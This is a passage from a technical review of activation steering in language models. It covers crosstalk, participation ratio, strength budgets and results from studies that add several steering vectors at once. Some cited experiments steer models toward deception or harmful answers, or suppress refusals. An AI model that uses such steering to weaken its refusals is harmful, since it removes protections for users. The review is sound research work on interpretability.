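The formulas use the full width of the residual stream as $N$, which is justified only if the vectors spread evenly over all its dimensions. A common measure of the spread is the participation ratio. It uses the variances $\lambda_i$ along the vectors' principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

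It equals $N$ when the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 when all the variance lies along a single line.

The participation ratio replaces $N$ in the crosstalk calculation. If vectors are independent draws from a distribution with mean zero, the dot product of two of them has variance $\sum\lambda_i^2$, and their average squared length is $\sum\lambda_i$. Their typical overlap is therefore $\sqrt{\sum\lambda_i^2}/\sum\lambda_i$, or $1/\sqrt{\text{PR}}$, and the signal-to-noise ratio becomes $s = \sqrt{\text{PR}/M}$.

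Recent measurements suggest that activations spread over far fewer dimensions than the residual stream has. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small models with 768 dimensions and found that the participation ratio dropped to roughly ten in the middle of the network, then rose to 70 or more at the last layer. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that 30 principal components accounted for 40–90% of the variance in six larger models with widths of around 5,000. Its prompts all had the same format, five examples and a question, which may have lowered the number of components needed.

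Crosstalk between steering vectors depends on how those vectors spread, which can differ from how activations spread. For each of three models, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) computed between 377 and 463 activation vectors for roles the model can play, and subtracted their average. Between 4 and 19 principal components then explained 70% of the variance. If $k$ components explain 70% of the variance, the participation ratio is at most $k/0.7^2$, which gives upper limits of 8 to 39 for these models. The typical overlap between two role vectors is therefore at least 0.16 in the model with the highest limit and 0.35 in the model with the lowest, compared with 0.016 for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Even if the overlaps have mixed signs, ten role vectors chosen at random would produce crosstalk of half a full push or more.

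Other sets of vectors seem more spread out. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) studied vectors for 15 software tools that a model can call, and needed 10 or 11 of the 14 possible components to explain 90% of their variance. The number of components rose with more tools, though more slowly than for independent random points. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that three components explained over 90% of the variance among vectors for five personality traits. That is weaker evidence of a shared subspace, since five vectors can span at most five dimensions.

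Estimates of dimension also depend heavily on the method. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that a few entries with very large values can dominate the variance. Some activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000. In models with such large activations in their middle layers, one or two components explained 50–90% of the variance in those layers, compared with hundreds of components in models without them. In *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a measure of dimension based on neighbouring activations fell with depth in five of seven models, while a measure based on the whole set rose.

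If activations are low-dimensional, with their variance in a few directions, a steering vector that avoids those directions gets less noise from them than the white-noise formula predicts. But steering vectors are differences between activations, so many probably lie partly in those directions.

### Later layers and actual behaviour

A VSA computes every readout with a dot product and then picks the strongest. In a transformer, later layers process the sum nonlinearly, starting with the rescaling that each layer applies to its input. This rescaling makes even orthogonal vectors interfere. Suppose that each steering vector is half as long as the activation and orthogonal to it and to the other vectors. When the sum is rescaled to length one, a single steering vector has a readout of $0.5/\sqrt{1.25} = 0.45$. With ten vectors, each has a readout of $0.5/\sqrt{3.5} = 0.27$, about 40% less.

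Later layers might also remove some of the crosstalk. A neuron that responds only above a threshold filters out small amounts of crosstalk, so a layer of such neurons could pass on strong readouts and suppress weak ones. However, a language model's training doesn't guarantee this for the vectors an operator adds. Such a layer would also let through any crosstalk above the threshold and suppress any intended steering effect below it.

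Later layers also respond more strongly to some directions than to others. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) identified the directions in which small changes to a hidden state most affect the model's next-token probabilities. At almost every layer, moving the hidden state along these sensitive directions had an effect orders of magnitude larger than moving it the same distance along the remaining ones. The effective number of sensitive directions increased with depth but remained far below the width of the residual stream.

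Plain overlap ignores these differences in sensitivity. A better measure might be $v_j^\top K v_k$, where $K$ is the matrix that Mudarisov and colleagues use to describe how sensitive the output is to small changes in each direction. This could help explain a result in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*. Its five vectors, for traits such as autonomy and persistence, were nearly orthogonal, so the overlap formula predicts that each gives any other trait at most 9% of a full push. Yet the vectors affected the behaviours that other vectors targeted, and the paper concludes that several distinct pushes lead to the same behavioural outcome.

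The matrix $K$ describes small changes and a single predicted token, whereas steering makes larger changes and aims to alter a whole reply. The second difference matters because a direction that seems to have no effect on one token may still affect the reply, as Guda (2026) shows in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*. In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion weights, the part of the stream most closely tied to the next token had fewer than 20 effective dimensions on prompts with one-word answers, and this number didn't grow with the model's width. But when Guda disturbed directions slightly further from the current prediction, the text changed several tokens later. The many remaining dimensions were also necessary for generating text.

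Correct retrieval is also a much simpler goal than good behaviour. Behaviours change by degrees, so a crosstalk of 0.3 may be trivial for one behaviour and obvious for another. Some requests conflict regardless of their vectors, since no reply can be both very brief and very thorough. The model must also remain competent, and the capacity formulas have no term for lost capability. *How Far Can You Steer?* chooses strengths for their effect on behaviour while limiting how much capability the model loses.

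### Do transformers work like VSAs?

The formulas would be more credible for steering if transformers already stored information as VSAs do. The strongest evidence that they do comes from Zhang and McCoy, who fitted a formula that binds each word to its grammatical role and adds the results. They tested it on sentences with one fixed structure, built from 77 occupations and five verbs. The formula explained over 60% of the variance in the activations of three language models, and over 90% in three models trained to produce sentence embeddings.

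Zhang and McCoy also tested whether this structure affects what a model does. Copying an activation from a sentence about a linguist into one about an actor can make the model name the linguist. They calculated the required change from their formula instead of copying the activation, and the effects correlated with those of real copies at above 0.999 across layers and token positions. This is good evidence that the formula captures something the model uses, at least for these simple sentences. They describe steering vectors as consistent with their account but did not test them.

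Even if the account is right, the capacity formulas don't follow from it. Zhang and McCoy bind vectors with the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Unbinding is exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, so filling more roles in a sentence adds no crosstalk between them. The random-vector formulas describe a different design, which allows some crosstalk in order to fit more items.

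Bronzini and colleagues trained a neural network to translate activations into VSA vectors of their own design, then unbound those vectors to recover concepts. Given an analogy such as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to", the method recovered the missing concept 83% of the time on average across six models. For Llama 3.1-8B, shuffling the activations reduced the recovery rate from 89% to 8%, so the information comes from the model. However, the translating network has more than 50 million weights and learned to produce the VSA format, so its success doesn't show that the model uses this format. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that causal tests are impossible because the translation only goes one way.

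They also report early results with a two-way version, which they used to switch a model's output from one language to another. The success rate ranged from 20% to 96% depending on the pair of languages. Each test removed one language vector and added another, so the tests don't measure how many vectors a sum can hold.

The broadest claim, that attention as a whole performs soft binding and unbinding, has the least direct support. Dhayalkar argues for it from the form of the equations and reports no experiments. He does propose an experiment that varies the number and similarity of the items in a sum and measures how well a model can still separate them. Searches of recent preprints, but not blogs or forums, found no study that has done this for steering vectors and compared the result with a VSA capacity formula.

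### Testable predictions

The theory makes several predictions that experiments with combined steering vectors could contradict:

- With strengths held fixed, quadrupling the number of vectors should double the typical push on an unrequested behaviour if the overlaps have mixed signs, and quadruple it if they all have the same sign.
- The sum $\sum_j \alpha_j\rho_{jk}$ should predict which unrequested behaviours change, and in which direction. Large changes where this sum is close to zero would mean that plain overlap is the wrong measure.
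- If later layers respond mainly to a few directions, overlaps weighted by that sensitivity should predict side effects better than plain overlaps do.
- Adding a few dozen random vectors should produce little crosstalk in a wide model. If the output degrades as much as it does with real steering vectors of the same total length, the cause is the size of the push rather than overlap.
- Across models of different widths, the number of vectors an operator can combine should depend on the participation ratio of the steering vectors. A wider model should help only if its steering vectors are also more spread out.

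## Experiments that add several steering vectors

Experiments that add several steering vectors to a language model range from almost complete failure with two vectors to apparent success with three. Nearly all of them should have succeeded if steering vectors behaved like random ones. The experiments rarely combine more than five vectors, and in 4,096 dimensions, five random vectors of equal strength give each other crosstalk of about 3% of the signal. Part of the variation in results arises because many steering vectors are unreliable even on their own.

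### How dependable one vector is

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) computed steering vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They added each vector at layer 15 and used a second language model to score how clearly the replies showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. For comparison, they prompted Llama to show each behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Mean score with steering | Mean score with a prompt |
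|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can amplify a tendency the model already has but cannot supply the knowledge that an identity requires. Formatting rules, their remaining category, gave mixed results. The ranking of the categories is less certain than the spread between them, because personas and formatting rules reached the highest scores in a separate sweep over steering strengths, above personality traits.

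Steering also made the replies less relevant and less coherent. Across all trials, mean relevance to the question was 44, compared with about 80 for prompting, and mean coherence was 49, compared with about 88. Behaviour scores rose with steering strength up to a moderate level and then fell, while relevance and coherence fell throughout.

Bas and Novak found little sign that a vector works better when its positive and negative examples lie further apart. The correlation between this separation and the behaviour score was only −0.045. With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong linear relation but not a weak one. They describe the separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in behaviour scores, so it's unclear which one they compared with the behaviour score. Using more examples did help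 for a vegan persona, where vectors computed from larger datasets still worked at higher strengths. This fits the earlier calculation, in which random error in a vector acts as extra noise.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, also found that some writing styles were easier to steer than others in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Bullet points, a formal tone and capitals for emphasis were among the ten most steerable styles in both models, and rhyme and screenplay format were among the ten least. Many vectors also had a weaker effect when the models wrote emails or summaries than when they answered the kind of short questions used to compute the vectors.

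### The arithmetic of joint success

An operator who wants several behaviours needs all of them in the same reply. If behaviour $i$ appears with probability $p_i$ and the behaviours are independent, all $n$ appear together with probability

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Even without interference, five behaviours that each appear independently in 90% of replies appear together in only 59% of them, and ten appear together in only 35%. For five to appear together in 90% of replies, each must appear in about 98%.

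The behaviours may not be independent. If each of the five succeeds in 90% of replies, joint success can range from 50%, when no two ever fail in the same reply, to 90%, when all the failures occur in the same replies, perhaps because those replies are garbled. A low joint score is therefore not evidence of interference unless one compares it with the score for each behaviour alone.

Written instructions are a useful baseline for steering vectors. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B instructions that a program can check, such as a language, a range of word counts, a letter case or a number of sentences. Across 11 of their 15 behaviours, the model followed a single instruction 94.8% of the time on average. If it followed each instruction independently, it would follow every instruction in a pair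 about 90% of the time and in a triple about 85% of the time. The measured rates were 90.7% and 83.7%, which is close to independence.

### Adding the vectors at one layer

Steering vectors did far worse on the same test. Radevski and colleagues used the method of Panickssery and colleagues and applied the sum of the vectors at layer 10. Only 1.6% of replies satisfied both constraints in a pair, and 0.6% satisfied all three in a triple. The replies that passed averaged 1.1 for quality on a scale from 1 to 5. Steering tokens, the trained alternative that Radevski and colleagues propose, reached 90.9% on pairs and 83.1% on triples.

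This result shows that the method fails on these constraints, but not that the vectors interfere. Two independent behaviours that each succeeded about 13% of the time would also have a joint rate of 1.6%, and Radevski and colleagues do not report how often the single vectors succeeded. They cite earlier evidence that such vectors do much worse than instructions on checkable constraints even when used alone. They also kept every vector at a strength of 3, which they had chosen for single behaviours. If the vectors were orthogonal and equally long, the combined vector would be 1.4 times as long as a single one for a pair and 1.7 times as long for a triple, which could be enough to break the output.

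The first multi-vector experiments also reported results for single vectors. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, tested Llama 2 7B Chat on five behaviours: short-sightedness about rewards, wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and political sycophancy. They asked the model questions with two possible answers and counted how often it chose the one that matched the behaviour. Four of the vectors worked in both directions when used alone. The sycophancy vector had almost no effect alone, so interference does not explain its later failure in combinations.

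They then combined all five into one vector at layer 15. They tried eight versions, which differed in whether they summed or averaged the vectors, whether they used tuned strengths or a strength of 1, and whether they added or subtracted the result. Only short-sightedness kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. Wealth-seeking lost most of its effect, and opposition to immigration generally moved the wrong way. Some versions made the model give the same answer to more than 95% of the questions.

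Averaging explains some of the weak effects, because the mean of five vectors contains each at a fifth of its strength. The short-sightedness vector worked best at a strength of 2 when used alone, so an average without tuned strengths included it at only a tenth of its best strength.

Crosstalk could explain a reversed effect, which dilution cannot. With the tuned strengths at layer 15, the vector against immigration has a strength of 1 and the other four have a combined strength of 5.5. If all five were equally long and this vector had an overlap of −0.2 with each of the others, the crosstalk would be −1.1, which outweighs the vector's own contribution of 1. The agreeableness vector is a plausible source of negative overlap, but van der Weij and colleagues do not report the overlaps, so this explanation is a guess.

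### Averaging, orthogonalising and using separate layers

Subbiah and colleagues compared several ways of combining the same vectors. They first tuned the layer and strength of each vector by itself, choosing the setting with the strongest style among those that kept coherence at 75 or above out of 100. Single styles then scored about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama. Every method of adding a second style lowered these scores:

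| Method for two styles | Qwen: points lost | Qwen: coherence | Llama: points lost | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum after removing overlap | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Mean of tuned vectors | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Mean of unit-length vectors, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Mean of unit-length vectors, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

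The low coherence in the first three rows suggests that the combined steering was too strong. Both vectors kept their tuned strengths when they were added at separate layers, so dilution cannot explain the loss. Each strength was already close to the limit for a single vector, and adding the second vector probably exceeded what the model could handle.

The last two rows have the opposite problem, because each vector gets weaker as more are added. Subbiah and colleagues scaled each vector to length one, averaged the vectors and multiplied the mean by a fixed number, about twice the typical length of a steering vector at that layer. With two vectors, each was therefore added at about the typical length, and with four, at about half of it. Some styles had needed a vector several times its original length even when steered alone, so scores would have dropped even without interference.

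This dilution also affects their test with more vectors, in which models wrote emails and summaries in up to four styles at once. Style scores fell with every method as the number of vectors grew, and with four vectors most methods showed no sign of the requested styles. But coherence rose for the averaged unit-length vectors. If $n$ such vectors are orthogonal, their mean has length $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four vectors together push the model only half as hard as one. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that the multiplier probably needs to grow with the number of vectors. The drop in style scores also includes the weakening they had already seen when they applied single vectors to these tasks.

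The first row of the table shows a test of whether overlap causes the loss. Before adding two vectors, Subbiah and colleagues removed from the second the component it shared with the first. If crosstalk were the main problem, this should have reduced the loss. In Qwen the loss was about the same as for separate layers, and in Llama about three points smaller. The test is weak because they removed the overlap only if both vectors had the same tuned layer and otherwise used separate layers, so the two methods were identical for some pairs. Removing the shared component also shortens the second vector.

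Adding vectors at separate layers had looked more promising in the earlier experiment by van der Weij and colleagues. When they added their five vectors at layers 11 to 15, one per layer, short-sightedness and wealth-seeking changed about as much as they did with single vectors. The effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were smaller and less stable. At strengths of 1 and −1, the model's next-token accuracy on ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

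It is unclear why using separate layers would help. A vector added at layer 11 stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so by layer 15 the stream contains all five vectors, much as if their sum had been added there. The layers in between may respond to each vector before the next one is added, which could make a difference. Tuning may also have contributed, because van der Weij and colleagues tried 81 values of a strength shared by all five vectors when using separate layers, but tested the combined vectors at only a few fixed strengths.

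### Does orthogonality predict success?

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (September 2026) reports the most favourable results. It tests three kinds of steering vector in two Llama and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. One kind switches replies from English to another language, one shortens them, and one makes the model less likely to refuse requests. The researchers added each vector at a layer and strength that had worked well for it alone, with the language vector at an early layer and the other two at a shared, later layer.

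Their score is the harmonic mean of one measure for each requested attribute and one for the reply's relevance. A harmonic mean stays low if any component is low, so a combination can't get a high score by sacrificing one attribute. They compared the vectors with prompts that asked for the same attributes:

| Combination | Compared with prompting | Variation between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Language and refusal suppression | higher on average in all four models | widest in the smallest Llama |
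| Language and conciseness | generally lower | larger than for the pair above |
| All three | higher in all four models | largest |

The overlaps between the three kinds of vector were close to zero at all depths, except for a slight positive overlap between language and conciseness at late layers. The pair with the smaller overlap did better, so the researchers conjecture that vectors may need to be orthogonal to be combined.

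There are only three possible pairs, and the researchers never steered with just conciseness and refusal suppression. The conjecture is therefore based on comparing two pairs that both include language, and these pairs differ in more than their overlaps. Models often refuse even when a prompt asks them not to, so prompting is a weak baseline for any combination that includes refusal suppression. But current models are good at following an instruction to answer briefly in German. Steering with language and refusal suppression could therefore outperform prompting, while steering with language and conciseness does worse than prompting, even if both pairs of vectors combined equally well.

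Adding the vectors at different layers also complicates the comparison. Overlap describes two vectors at the same layer, but the researchers added the language vector at a much earlier layer than the others, so several layers had already processed its effects before the conciseness vector was added. The two pairs also differ in overlap mainly at late layers, after the researchers had added both vectors.

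The sign of the overlap also does not fit the researchers' explanation that vectors without shared components cannot overwrite each other. According to the readout formula, a positive overlap between two vectors with positive strengths strengthens the push toward both behaviours. A slight positive overlap could cause an overshoot, but it would not make one vector cancel the other.

The researchers also compared languages within each combination. In the larger Qwen model, adding refusal suppression lowered the score only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with the refusal vector at late layers. They call this preliminary support and say that the relationship is imperfect. The conciseness results may be confounded by how many tokens each language needs for the same text. Languages that need more tokens had larger overlaps with the conciseness vector, and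 their replies also count as longer because the conciseness score compares token counts.

The overlap between steering vectors does not always predict whether they allow independent control. At early layers, the vectors for different languages had overlaps between about 0.6 and 1.0, so a push towards German was also a strong push towards French. Yet steering towards a particular language worked best at the earliest layer tested. A reply is usually in one language, so the strongest push may determine which one, as in VSA cleanup. Large overlaps then do little harm as long as the intended language gets the strongest push. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, the five trait vectors affected one another's behaviours although they were nearly orthogonal.

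### Two opposed personas

Opposed behaviours should be a hard case for addition, because their effects ought to cancel. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Creative Collision*, computed one vector from passages associated with Steven Spielberg's hopeful films and one from passages associated with Martin Scorsese's darker ones, each relative to the same neutral texts. They mixed the two in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights:

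$$v = (1-a)\,v_{\text{Spielberg}} + a\,v_{\text{Scorsese}}$$

They added the mixture at each of layers 20 to 38 and asked the model for a short scene in which a character faces a moral choice.

The two vectors had an overlap of 0.29, so they were not opposites. They overlap probably because both contain whatever distinguishes film scenes from other stories, and adding them reinforces this shared part. When two vectors have the same length, an equal mixture has no component along their difference, since $(u+v)\cdot(u-v) = |u|^2 - |v|^2 = 0$. In theory, an equal mixture should therefore make scenes more cinematic without favouring either director.

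A classifier assigned the equal mixture to Spielberg with a probability of about 1.0. At $a = 0.75$, the readouts were 0.47 for Spielberg and 0.82 for Scorsese, but the classifier still gave Spielberg a probability of 0.97. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that the hopeful Spielberg persona suppresses the dark Scorsese one. They suggest that the model's training already inclines it towards positive stories.

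However, when only the Scorsese vector was added, the classifier still gave Spielberg a probability of 0.49. If the vector can't produce recognisable Scorsese text alone, its weakness in a mixture doesn't show that it was suppressed. The classifier could also only choose between the two directors, so it may have assigned ordinary or garbled text to Spielberg by default. Separating these explanations would require the classifier's score for unsteered scenes.

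Mixing appeared to preserve coherence. At twice the basic strength, the mixtures with $a = 0.25$ and $a = 0.5$ had a perplexity of about 8 to 9, while the single vectors reached about 28 and 20. Perplexity is lower when the unsteered model assigns a text higher probability, which suggests the text is more fluent. Sahoo and Shenk point out that an equal mixture is only 0.8 times as long as either vector, so it steers the model less strongly. But at this strength, the mixtures also produced extremely long run-on sentences, so low perplexity does not guarantee good writing.

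### Is a joint behaviour the sum of its parts?

Even without crosstalk, the sum of two steering vectors could miss something that exists only when the two behaviours occur together. For example, an assistant that both generates ideas and criticises their logic may need to do something that neither activity requires alone. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* by computing a steering vector directly for the combination.

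They used Carl Jung's eight mental functions, such as introverted thinking and extraverted intuition, only as labels, since the typology lacks good scientific support. Three models with four to eight billion weights played more than 2,100 fictional characters and filled in a questionnaire for each. For a single function, the steering vector was the mean activation of the ten highest-scoring characters minus that of the ten lowest-scoring ones. For a joint vector, the researchers ranked the characters by the sum of two scores instead. They then looked for the weights that best reproduced the joint vector from the two single ones:

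$$v_{12} = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + r$$

The joint vector has length one, so the length of the remainder $r$ is 0 if a combination reproduces it perfectly and 1 if the single vectors explain nothing. It also determines the overlap between the joint vector and its best approximation, $\sqrt{1-|r|^2}$. Averaged over 12 pairs of functions, the remainders correspond to these approximate overlaps:

| Model | Remainder, matching functions | Overlap | Remainder, unrelated functions | Overlap |
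|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

In Llama, a typical remainder accounts for only about 14% of the joint vector's squared length, though Zai and colleagues call the remainders substantial. But even unrelated functions reproduce much of the joint vector, so all the vectors seem to share a large component. The remainders also varied between pairs, and introverted sensing with extraverted intuition left remainders of 0.60 to 0.68 in all three models.

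The choice of characters affects these figures in both directions. A character with a high combined score is also likely to rank high on one of the two functions, so the groups probably share members, which makes the vectors look more alike. But with only ten characters at each end, chance differences between the groups increase the remainder, so it is unclear how much of it comes from the joint behaviour.

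The best weights were often far from equal. In Llama, the best weights for reproducing introverted thinking with extraverted intuition were 0.93 and 0.25, so adding the two vectors with equal weights would give a different direction. A vector computed directly for this pair moved both questionnaire scores, but Zai and colleagues did not steer with the fitted combination, so its effect on behaviour is unknown.

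### Combining in-context task vectors

In-context task vectors allow a stricter test, because the model's answers under a combination of them can be scored as right or wrong. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built such vectors in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. For each task, they averaged the outputs of ten attention heads over many prompts with examples, then added the ten averages to get what they call a function vector.

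They then composed tasks on lists of words. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item, another is to copy the last, and a third is to name the capital of the first. From these they constructed a vector for naming the capital of the last:

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

The subtraction removes the unwanted instructions, to choose the first item and to copy it. It also removes one copy of whatever all the list prompts have in common, which a plain sum would count twice. The table gives the share of correct answers for the composed vector, for a vector computed from examples of the full task, and for an ordinary prompt with ten examples:

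| Task on the last item | Composed vector | The task's own vector | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the antonym | 7% | 2% | 25% |
| Capitalise the word | 76% | 64% | 91% |
| Name the capital | 60% | 15% | 32% |
| Translate into French | 6% | 16% | 45% |
| Put into the past tense | 29% | 18% | 89% |
| Put into the plural | 29% | 28% | 90% |
| Give the capitalised first letter | 95% | 76% | 75% |
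| Name the company behind a product | 41% | 30% | 35% |

The composed vector did better than the task's own vector on seven of the eight tasks, though by only one point for plurals. It also did better than the prompt with examples on three tasks. But it scored 30% or less on half of the tasks, including two that the model did almost perfectly when given examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition may work here because selecting a word and transforming it use different mechanisms. Two tasks that use the same mechanism might combine less well.

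*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) tested pairs of competing tasks, such as translation into German and into Italian, by replacing an activation in Llama-3 8B with a weighted average of the two in-context task vectors. Changing the weights changed the probabilities of the two answers, and in most cases these remained the two most likely answers. However, irrelevant answers received more probability than when the prompt itself contained a mixture of examples for the two tasks.

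This is a weaker success than an operator needs from steering vectors. The model has to choose one next token, so the two tasks split the probability instead of the model carrying out both. The weights also add up to 1, which keeps the combined vector from being much longer than its parts.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in several ways that affect the outcome more directly than the number of vectors does:

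| Experiment | Vectors | Where they enter | Strength in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radevski and colleagues | 2–3 | one layer | same as alone |
| van der Weij and colleagues, combined | 5 | one layer | same as alone, set to 1, or a fifth of either |
| van der Weij and colleagues, separate | 5 | five layers | one shared strength, tried at many values |
| Subbiah and colleagues | 2–4 | one or several layers | same as alone, or reduced by averaging |
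| *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* | 2–3 | two layers | same as alone |
| Sahoo and Shenk | 2 | 19 layers | weights that add up to 1 |

The choice of strengths probably explains more of the results than any other factor. If each vector keeps the strength that suited it when used alone, the total strength grows with each addition and the output may become incoherent. Averaging the vectors instead keeps the text coherent but weakens each behaviour. Subbiah and colleagues found both patterns with the same vectors and models. An experiment that uses only one of these rules may therefore show a decline that better-chosen strengths would reduce.

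The results of combining vectors also depend on how well each vector works alone. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* used attributes that single vectors could steer reliably. Radevski and colleagues chose precise constraints, for which single vectors were already known to be weak, and Subbiah and colleagues included many styles that barely worked. These choices would make the joint results differ even if the vectors never affected one another.

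The studies also define success differently. Radevski and colleagues required every constraint to hold in the same reply, so their joint score can be low even if each vector succeeds fairly often. Subbiah and colleagues averaged the scores for each style, so a high score on one style can partly offset a low score on another. When a combination is compared with a prompt, the result also depends on how well the model follows that prompt.

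Separate layers are a less convincing explanation. Adding the vectors at separate layers helped in the Llama 2 experiment, but the strengths also differed there. In newer models with tuned strengths, it reduced coherence about as much as adding them all at one layer. In the 2026 experiments, the language vectors were most effective at an early layer and the other two kinds at later layers, so using separate layers may simply have allowed each vector to act where it worked best.

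None of these experiments varied the overlap between vectors while keeping their strengths, layers and single-vector success rates the same, so none can show how much of the loss comes from crosstalk.

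## Total steering strength and the breakdown of output

When steering vectors are added to a language model's activation, the remaining layers have to compute with the changed activation, and the text degrades once the change is too large. Each vector adds to that change, even if it is orthogonal to all the others. Crosstalk theory does not include this limit, because doubling every steering strength doubles both signal and crosstalk and leaves their ratio the same.

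### A budget for the combined push

Suppose an operator adds $M$ vectors of length one at the same layer, each at strength $\alpha$, and every pair has overlap $\rho$. The squared length of the sum consists of $M$ terms equal to $\alpha^2$ and $M(M-1)$ cross terms equal to $\alpha^2\rho$, so the sum has length

$$L = \alpha\sqrt{M\,(1+(M-1)\rho)}$$

Let $\alpha_{\min}$ be the smallest strength at which a single vector changes behaviour noticeably, and let $r\,\alpha_{\min}$ be the largest total length at which the text stays coherent. If every vector gets the minimum strength, the sum stays within the limit as long as

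$$M\,(1+(M-1)\rho) \le r^2$$

At most $r^2$ orthogonal vectors therefore fit, or four when $r = 2$. If each pair of vectors has an overlap of 0.3, the sum of two has a squared length of 2.6 and the sum of three has 4.8, so only two fit within the same limit of 4.

| Overlap | Vectors that fit, $r = 2$ | $r = 3$ | $r = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
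| 0.8 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

These figures illustrate the principle for equal vectors at one layer and do not describe any particular model. They are much smaller than the crosstalk limit of 47 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Unless $r$ is about 7 or more, adding vectors uses up the budget before it reaches the crosstalk limit.

Real steering vectors rarely have equal lengths. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) found that the raw vectors for different traits in a small Llama model differed in length by up to a factor of 2.8, and that which trait had the longest vector depended on the layer. If two orthogonal vectors differ by that factor, the longer one accounts for 89% of the squared length of their sum, leaving little of the allowable total strength for the shorter one.

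The calculation may also overstate the problem caused by overlap. If a behaviour depends on its readout, the operator can lower the strengths of overlapping vectors, as in the earlier example with ten vectors, making their sum shorter than it would be for orthogonal vectors. But this reduction comes entirely from the component the vectors share, so it helps only if that component contributes to each behaviour, and not if the behaviours depend on how the vectors differ.

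Averaging the vectors keeps the sum short but weakens each vector more than necessary. Suppose the operator averages $M$ orthogonal vectors and multiplies the mean by the largest tolerated strength, $r\,\alpha_{\min}$. Each vector then has strength $r\,\alpha_{\min}/M$, which is too weak once $M$ exceeds $r$, so at $r = 2$ the operator can combine at most two vectors. Scaling the sum to the largest tolerated length would instead give each vector strength $r\,\alpha_{\min}/\sqrt{M}$, which is enough for up to $r^2$ vectors. For orthogonal vectors, the multiplier that Subbiah and colleagues applied to their averages should therefore grow as $\sqrt{M}$.

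### How wide the usable range is

Steering strengths can be compared between models only as a fraction of the activation's length. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), strengths of 60 in a Qwen model and 2 in a Llama model had similar effects because both were about 14% of that length.

Some behaviours need little steering on this relative scale, which leaves room for more than one vector. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that fairly small changes were often enough to switch a model from English to Chinese, and that larger ones more often produced unstable or degenerate text. Other behaviours need more steering. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered a model between calm and stormy prose at 28 layers, with strengths from 5% to 50% of the activation's length. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but coherence declined at the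 higher ones. Moving from calm to storm was easier than moving back, so $r$ can differ between the two directions of one vector.

Stronger steering also eventually stops strengthening the behaviour, as Bas and Novak found. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, looked for the range in which each vector's effect rises steadily with its strength. For a vector related to power in Llama 2 7B Chat, this range ran from about −0.6 to 0.5 times the vector's original length, so the common default strength of 1 was too high. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, observed a similar rise and fall when they steered models towards harmful answers, and the fall coincided with degenerate output.

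A fixed strength must also work across many prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that steering may be unreliable because different inputs need very different strengths. If so, the strength must be high enough to steer the most resistant prompt without breaking the output on the most fragile one, so the usable range is narrower than for any single prompt.

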